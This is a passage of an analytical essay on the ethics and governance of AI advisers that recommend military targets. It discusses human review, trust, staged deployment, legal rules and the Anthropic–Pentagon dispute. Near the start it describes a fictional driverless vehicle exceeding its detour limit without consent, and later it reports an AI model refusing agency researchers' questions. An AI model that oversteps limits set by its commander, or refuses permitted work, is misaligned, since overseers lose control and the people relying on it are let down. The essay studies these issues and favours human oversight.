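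Hepworth and colleagues give the fictional example of a driverless vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to consult him if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a 7 percent detour, the vehicle's message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when he finds out. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as good initiative, and here it probably is. But the vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could enforce it, which would be alarming in software that selects targets.

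Both proposals concern autonomous systems, but a directive may suit an adviser even better, since a person still sees each case. It could, for example, bar the software from recommending any fixed site that nobody has checked against a recent image. But nobody can foresee every case, and the medical comparison is limited because a commander's directive governs other people's lives rather than the commander's own body.

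Michael Santoro, a professor of management, makes the third proposal in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He argues that last-minute human overrides are the least reliable way to correct an AI's errors in combat. Suppose soldiers have a vague report of a threat involving a white van, and a white van appears. Santoro says designers and senior leaders should decide in advance how much risk to civilians to accept, because that is a question of policy that a frightened operator shouldn't have to settle on the spot. He thinks operators should watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a sudden change in the pattern of its targets.

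Santoro is right that the threshold for action shouldn't depend on who is on shift. His case against overrides is strongest when the operator has no more information than the system, and he limits his conclusion to that situation. But an analyst who has just taken a call from a construction firm has information the system lacks. Watching for patterns comes too late to protect the people in the first van. Santoro offers no data. An override that can only stop a strike doesn't increase the risk to civilians near the target.

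The three proposals can be combined, with leaders setting the threshold, commanders writing the directive and handlers testing the software. Teams would still need a late check, because some of the most important facts arrive late.

### Why is the organisation the hardest part?

*Trust in AI*, a report by Balis and O'Neill (2022) for the London defence think tank RUSI, identifies five points at which people must trust a military AI: the decision to use it, its data, how it processes that data, its outputs and the organisation around it. Balis and O'Neill say that trust at these points multiplies, so if it is zero at one point, the total is zero. If each could be scored at 0.9, the total would be about 0.59. But nobody has a unit for measuring trust in an organisation, so the multiplication is best read as a metaphor.

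They consider the organisation the hardest of the five to change, because that involves changing headquarters, careers and who may decide what. A British joint headquarters once reorganised itself around four functions (understand, design, operate and enable) but later returned to the traditional staff branches. A 2021 exercise using AI tools then exposed weaknesses in the traditional structure.

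An organisation can also defeat every other measure in this section. On-screen warnings achieve little if superiors reward speed, as the reports of ignored alerts before the Minab strike suggest.

Balis and O'Neill recommend sharing positive stories from exercises and operations, but a force that shares only its successes will teach people to trust a bad system as readily as a good one. Their idea of "continuing trustworthiness" is better. It would require continued proof that an AI, like an aircraft, is fit for use.

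Their best example comes from the French Army. When it introduced machines to pack parachutes, paratroopers lost confidence in them. The Army restored their confidence by making the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed. One safe landing is little evidence about a failure rate of one in a thousand, but having to jump gave the supervisor an excellent reason to check the machine. A commander who sets a quota of 60 targets an hour could similarly spend a shift reviewing targets at that rate.

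### One recommendation from start to finish

The table shows one recommendation passing through these safeguards. The numbers are illustrative and are calculated as if each new piece of evidence were independent of the others. The commander has set a 90 percent threshold for a strike.

| Step | What happens | Chance of a launcher | Trust in the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the shift | A handler tests the current version on recent local cases | – | Starts from the record: 42 of 60 similar labels correct |
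| 2. First look | The analyst records "unsure" before seeing the label | – | No change |
| 3. Label and sources | The AI labels the vehicle a launcher | 70% | Falls if the software or the weather has changed since the test |
| 4. Separate source | She finds a radio intercept, three times as likely if it is a launcher | 88% | Rises a little for this label |
| 5. Blind review | A colleague sees what looks like a launch rail, four times as likely if it is a launcher | 97% | Rises again for this label |
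| 6. Search for contrary evidence | The dissenter finds a construction firm's call about a broken-down crane, twenty times as likely if it is a crane | 58% | Falls for this label |
| 7. Decision | The commander refuses the strike and records why | 58% | No change: a refusal doesn't show that the AI was wrong |
| 8. Outcome | A new image shows a crane | About 0% | Falls: 42 of 61 correct |

A team that stopped at step 5 would have passed the threshold and killed the driver. A team therefore has to search for contrary evidence even when everyone is confident, unless the launcher appears about to fire.

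The AI's record falls only from 70 to 69 percent. The analyst may feel much more suspicious of it after such a narrow escape, but one more error in 61 cases doesn't justify a large change in trust. If the handler reviewed the 19 wrong labels and found that 15 were for cranes, however, the unit would have good reason to distrust "launcher" labels near construction work and to go on trusting them elsewhere about as much as before.

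## Must the ethics be settled before deployment?

More than 100,000 people already use Maven, so it is too late to settle the ethics before deploying that system. But armed forces in effect deploy an adviser again whenever they give it a new task, a new underlying model or a new group of users, and they could require answers to some ethical questions each time. Some people want all the ethical questions settled first. Others want to deploy now and fix problems as they appear. A third group would settle some questions in advance and work out the rest during limited use.

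### The case for settling them first

The simplest reason to wait is that errors kill people, and a later correction can't help those already killed, such as the crane driver. Using an AI adviser also changes the organisation. Analysts get out of practice, and commanders plan campaigns around 1,000 targets a day. By the time a fault is obvious, they would have to scale back the fighting to return to the old way of working.

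Contracts are hard to reverse too. In March 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses, the Pentagon decided to stop using Claude. It set a deadline of 30 September, almost seven months later, for ending all work with the company. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in mid-September that the classified work was about to finish moving. So an army can drop a supplier, but slowly, even when the defence secretary is determined to. The Pentagon was also replacing one company's AI with other companies' AI, which is surely easier than learning to work without any.

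Requiring the ethics to be settled before deployment is reasonable only if "settled" means that somebody has decided who answers for mistakes and what tests the system must pass. An army could do that in months. If it means agreement on how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a launcher, no army will ever deploy an adviser, and officers will go on making that judgement without agreement, as they do now.

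### The case for deploying now

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is the best-known advocate of speed. In his AI strategy of January 2026, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he told commanders to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" may mean a model's fit with its users' intentions, but it could also mean just agreement between offices, since he made a similar remark in a speech while complaining about committees. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development*, he also listed testing and evaluation among the barriers the department would treat as "operational risks".

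The moral argument for speed is that delay costs lives if the AI is better than the people it would help. How much it costs depends on how sure we are that the AI is better. Suppose a force makes 1,000 strikes a month, of which 20 are wrongful. With an AI adviser, it would make 10 wrongful strikes a month if the AI works as hoped, which is 70 percent likely, and 40 if the AI has a hidden flaw. Suppose also that three months of either testing or use would reveal the flaw. (All the figures are illustrative, and they leave out the harm from missed launchers.)

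| Policy | Expected wrongful strikes in a year |
|---|---|
| Never deploy | 240 |
| Deploy everywhere and never withdraw | 228 |
| Test for three months, then deploy only if there is no flaw | 177 |
| Deploy everywhere, then withdraw after three months if there is a flaw | 174 |

Deploying at once and withdrawing a flawed system gives the lowest total, but only three strikes fewer than testing first. Leaving a flawed system in place for the remaining nine months would cause 180 extra strikes. Assuming testing always finds the flaw, deploying first is better only if the force is more than about 94 percent likely to notice the flaw in use and act on it. That would be hard to achieve because units often never learn what they hit.

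Advocates of speed can rightly answer that tests miss flaws too. If three months of testing were no more likely than three months of use to get a flawed system withdrawn, the delay would do harm and no good. And if the force already had excellent evidence that the AI worked, waiting three months would cause 30 wrongful strikes with no benefit in return. The case for deploying quickly therefore gets stronger as the evidence improves, so it is odd for its advocates to be impatient with testing, which provides that evidence.

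The second argument is that rivals won't wait. An army that takes an hour longer than its enemy would to find a launcher may lose the people the launcher was aimed at. But a rival's haste is no evidence that our own adviser works, and an adviser that mistakes cranes for launchers wastes missiles as well as lives. In National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University says commanders want to avoid friendly fire, civilian casualties and wrongly identified targets because they want their missions to succeed. Self-interest protects an army's own soldiers fairly well, but it probably protects the enemy's civilians less, because the army doesn't suffer most of the harm from killing them.

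Competition is also a poor argument against quick checks. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons. The memo allows temporary approvals when tests show a low or manageable risk, and legal reviews are expected to take about ten days. Officials must explain in writing why they refused a request, but the published summary mentions no such requirement for approvals. This favours approval, as would a targeting screen that required a reason only for refusals.

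The third argument is that some problems appear only in use. Maven's early failures in Somalia and Ukraine support this. But the special operators in Somalia were a small group who could disconnect the software and carry on. Their experience supports trying an adviser early but doesn't justify giving it to everybody.

### Learning in stages

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the difficulty that both sides face, now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, we can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time we know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to correct, because forecasts are hard to improve.

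The philosopher Ibo van de Poel developed a similar idea in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He calls a technology experimental if people have so little experience of operating it that they can't yet assess its risks and benefits, and he proposes sixteen conditions for introducing one responsibly. Among other things, those in charge should introduce the technology only if they have no other reasonable way to learn what they need to know. They should also contain the risks, expand gradually, monitor what happens, avoid becoming dependent on it, and be able and willing to stop.

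A unit with an AI adviser that labels launchers could first run it alongside its working staff without showing anyone its answers. Next, the AI could give only advice against striking, such as a warning that a building may be a school. A wrong warning may let a launcher escape, but it can't add a strike on civilians. The unit could then use the AI's "launcher" labels in open country, and only later near buildings.

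Somebody must set a standard for each step in advance, or every step will seem to have gone well enough. Suppose the standard is 3,000 independent cases without a grave error, enough to be fairly sure that the rate is below one in 1,000. At the pace of the Iran campaign, a force would have that many cases in about nine days if it investigated every strike, or about three months if it learned the truth about one in ten. A force that investigates its strikes can therefore gather evidence quickly in war, but people will be harmed before that evidence is complete.

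War is also when an army is most tempted to skip stages. A commander facing a first day like the one in Iran will want every tool available. A staged plan should therefore include a rule for the outbreak of war. The simplest is that the adviser may do only the tasks it has passed tests for.

### Can people in a war zone be subjects of an experiment?

Van de Poel took many of his conditions from medical ethics. Several require that the people at risk be informed, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw. These conditions can't be met for a family in an apartment building near the launcher. Nobody will tell them that the army is trying out new software, and they can't opt out of the war.

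One response is that people near a target aren't experimental subjects. Every weapon has a first use, and the law has never required an army to get consent from people near a lawful target. An army also strikes a launcher to stop it firing, and what it learns about the AI adviser is a by-product.

This is partly right. If the army would have made the same strike without the AI and on equally good evidence, the family are victims of a war and not of an experiment. But if the army strikes a doubtful target partly to see how well the system performs, or accepts a known gap in testing because the campaign will fill it, it is putting the family at risk to gain knowledge, which makes them research subjects. The Nuremberg Code, written in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors, made voluntary consent essential for research on people.

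Medicine does allow some research without consent. Since 1996, American rules have let doctors test emergency treatments on patients who can't respond, such as people in cardiac arrest. Existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patient must stand to benefit directly. Researchers must also consult the community beforehand and tell the public about the study and its results.

Armies can't hold a public meeting in an enemy city, but they could meet some of the other conditions by publishing error rates, letting outsiders examine the records and compensating victims. The most useful condition is direct benefit. The family stands to benefit from an adviser that finds schools on old maps or tells cranes from launchers better than the analysts do. They gain nothing from one meant to find more targets per day, even if each target is lawful. So trying out the first kind of adviser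 in a war is much easier to justify than trying out the second.

### What do the existing rules require?

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which cover advisers as well as weapons. Its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and "governable" includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But under these principles, people should exercise "appropriate" levels of judgement, and Lyngaas points out in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the same elastic word appears in the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

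That directive, number 3000.09, is more specific. It requires realistic testing and, for some autonomous weapons, review by senior officials before development and again before use. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, criticise it for leaving out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think the omission rests on a mistaken assumption that such software leaves human judgement intact. The omission isn't total, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out targets to an operator. The directive could therefore apply to software built into a missile launcher, but Maven isn't part of any particular weapon.

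Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the directive require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. This would limit the pace, but perhaps less than it seems. With four stages and five minutes per review, a cell of 20 people could review 720 targets in a twelve-hour shift. That is about twice the average daily number of strikes on Iran, but less than the first day's total.

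#### Is an adviser a "means or method of warfare"?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also contains the duty to verify targets, requires a legal review of new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party to the treaty, but it conducts legal reviews of its weapons as a matter of policy.

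On a narrow reading, Article 36 doesn't cover advisers, because software that recommends a target doesn't itself injure anyone, and no one thinks a state must review its maps and radios. A broader reading would cover some of them, because a method of warfare includes how an army chooses what to attack, and a system that proposes thousands of targets a day changes that a great deal. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued for reviewing decision-support systems under Article 36, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to make such reviews mandatory. The broader reading seems better for software that nominates or ranks targets, but not for software that schedules truck repairs.

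A review may achieve little if reviewers consider only whether anyone could use the adviser lawfully. A careful analyst with plenty of time can lawfully use a poor adviser, just as a careful soldier can lawfully use an inaccurate rifle. Reviewers would also have to consider the adviser's error rate on the intended task and how much time operators will have. They would need to repeat the review after a significant update, because the software may then differ substantially from the version they approved.

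#### Britain, NATO and the international texts

Britain's JSP 936 (2024), a Ministry of Defence directive on "dependable" AI, applies to AI across defence, and so to AI advisers. Parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. NATO agreed six principles in 2021, including lawfulness, reliability, and responsibility and accountability. Such commitments don't seem to slow procurement much, since NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025 after a process that it said took only six months.

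The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It deals more directly with the problems operators face. Endorsing states say they will train people to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed in resolution 79/239 that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. A further resolution in 2025 arranged informal talks in Geneva for 2026. The other main forum is the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. About 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text. The United States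 and China did not sign.

| Rule | Covers advisers? | Main demand before use | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles | Yes | Reliable, traceable systems that people can switch off | Pentagon policy |
| Directive 3000.09 | Mostly not | Realistic testing, and senior review of some weapons | Binding within the Pentagon |
| Article 36 | Disputed | Legal review | Binding on parties to the treaty |
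| JSP 936 | Yes | Responsible officers and ethical risk assessment | Binding within the British ministry |
| NATO principles | Yes | General principles | Political commitment |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Testing, training and senior oversight | Not binding |
| UN and REAIM texts | Yes | General principles | Not binding |

States have therefore agreed most easily on commitments that require no specific action. The most detailed rules available to an American analyst are in a directive that mostly doesn't apply to her software.

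### Do the people building these systems follow the rules?

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on how far the Pentagon has put its principles into practice. It asked officials from ten AI projects about six tenets that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo. Most had taken at least first steps to follow them. But according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use.

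The ten projects, some of them at an early stage, are a tiny sample of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had counted by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Still, the three "don't know" answers weaken the case for deploying now or in stages, since both approaches rely on noticing problems once a system is in use.

The Pentagon's responsible-AI office has had too few people to deal with the ethics while AI is being deployed. It had filled three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's own plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing and the council but hadn't carried them out by late October.

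### Anthropic, the Pentagon and permitted uses

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about who may set limits on a system already in use. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. According to Bloomberg, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

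Both had a point. A company that builds a model is well placed to know where it fails, and can reasonably refuse to supply it for tasks the model can't do safely. Such a refusal matters because, as Lyngaas reports, the law makes commanders responsible for targeting but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI. But voters can't remove a supplier as they can a government, and commanders need to know that their software will work when they need it. A private contract is also a poor place for rules about war, because the public may never see it and it binds only one company.

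In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude its products from defence work. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts split:

- On 27 August, a federal court in California struck down one of them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judge found it invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional retaliation against the company for speaking publicly.
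- On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. This second law, in the majority's view, requires no hostile intent. The majority also held that the order was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

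The second designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court appears not to have decided by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

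The government had evidence that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and it feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the appeals court found this concern reasonable. The concern is reasonable, and it applies to any AI adviser. A refusal is most dangerous in a headquarters that can no longer get the answer any other way, so the concern is also a reason to keep analysts who can do the work without software.

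OpenAI has similar limits. It says its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits themselves than to their wording or to who would enforce them, but it is hard to tell without seeing the contracts.

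Neither company's limits rule out advice to a human who makes the final decision. While Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about autonomous weapons, commanders were using Claude to help flag targets in Iran. None of the disputed terms would have set how reliable that advice had to be or how much time an analyst had to check it.

### Doctrine first, guidelines later

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg, which saw the document, reports that it describes current practice as "human in the loop" and anticipates future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The document states that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't provide any.

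Doctrine is often general, and other documents can fill in the details. The new version also warns against over-reliance on AI, says more about reducing civilian harm and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. But the Pentagon itself says the ethical guidelines are missing for the future that officers are now planning around.

Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that in June President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September. By early December there seems to have been no public report of a revised directive, though the Pentagon can approve important documents quietly, as it did with the April doctrine.

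Revising the directive may not help with advisers anyway. The order concerns autonomy in weapon systems, and much of the argument about the directive is over what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, for instance, wants to update the existing definitions. Better definitions of weapons would still not cover software that isn't a weapon, such as an adviser. The same presidential memorandum also called for governance policies for AI across national security systems, which would be a more natural place for rules on advice.

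On 30 September, Hegseth announced a plan to create an Autonomous Warfare Command to build up drones and robots across the armed forces. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can establish the command under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

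Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth's team aims to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly operating by 1 October. None of the milestones she lists concerns testing or legal review, though a one-page memo might leave those to other documents. The command covers unmanned systems rather than advisers, but if an AI adviser supplies the drones' targets, its errors will pass through fewer people before reaching the weapon.

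### What can be fixed before use?

Armies can settle four matters in advance without resolving any deep dispute in ethics.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI helped to generate the target. That is useful, but to keep that person from becoming a moral crumple zone, named people should also be accountable for the decisions to adopt the system, accept its error rate and set the daily number of targets. At a 2025 hearing, Congressman Don Bacon said that the Pentagon has plenty of principles but often "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times.

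The army should list the tasks the adviser may do and forbid all others until someone has tested it on them. This would keep officers from using a system approved for labelling vehicles to predict the enemy's next move just because it was easy to ask. A new model should have to requalify for the listed tasks. Many Pentagon users now have a new model because the Pentagon has moved away from Claude.

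Testers should choose the comparison group, the acceptable error rate and the test conditions before they see the results. Otherwise they tend to accept a disappointing score, especially when a campaign is about to start. If an adviser has been tested only on summer images, the army can decide that summer what it will do in winter.

An analyst should be able to stop a single recommendation, and a commander should be able to stop using the AI adviser in his unit. Someone with no quota of targets to meet should be able to suspend it everywhere, and the army should agree beforehand on what would trigger a suspension, such as two grave errors of the same kind in a week. None of these powers will work unless the staff can carry on without the AI, so they need to practise working without it.

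Some moral limits can also go on this list. A government can decide in advance which strikes need approval from someone more senior, as the United States did in 2003, even though it can't say exactly how many deaths a particular target is worth.

### What can only use reveal?

An army cannot learn from tests before deployment how carefully an analyst will check her two-hundred-thousandth recommendation, because nobody has yet seen that many. It also cannot learn how the enemy will adapt, because testers playing the enemy will think of only some of its tricks.

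It is also unclear what commanders will do with the time an AI adviser saves them. Officers who intend to examine each target more closely may instead pursue more targets once a war begins. Moral deskilling is even harder to detect, and it would take years to find out whether it had happened.

An army can't answer these questions yet, but it can prepare to. It can record what operators saw and how long they took, investigate a random sample of strikes and planned refusals, and give the results to people authorized to end the trial. Before it introduces the adviser, it also has to record how accurate its analysts are, how many targets they review and how many civilians are killed, or it won't be able to tell later what the adviser changed. The Polish study of colonoscopies could detect a fall in doctors' unaided performance only because the hospitals had figures from before they introduced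 AI.
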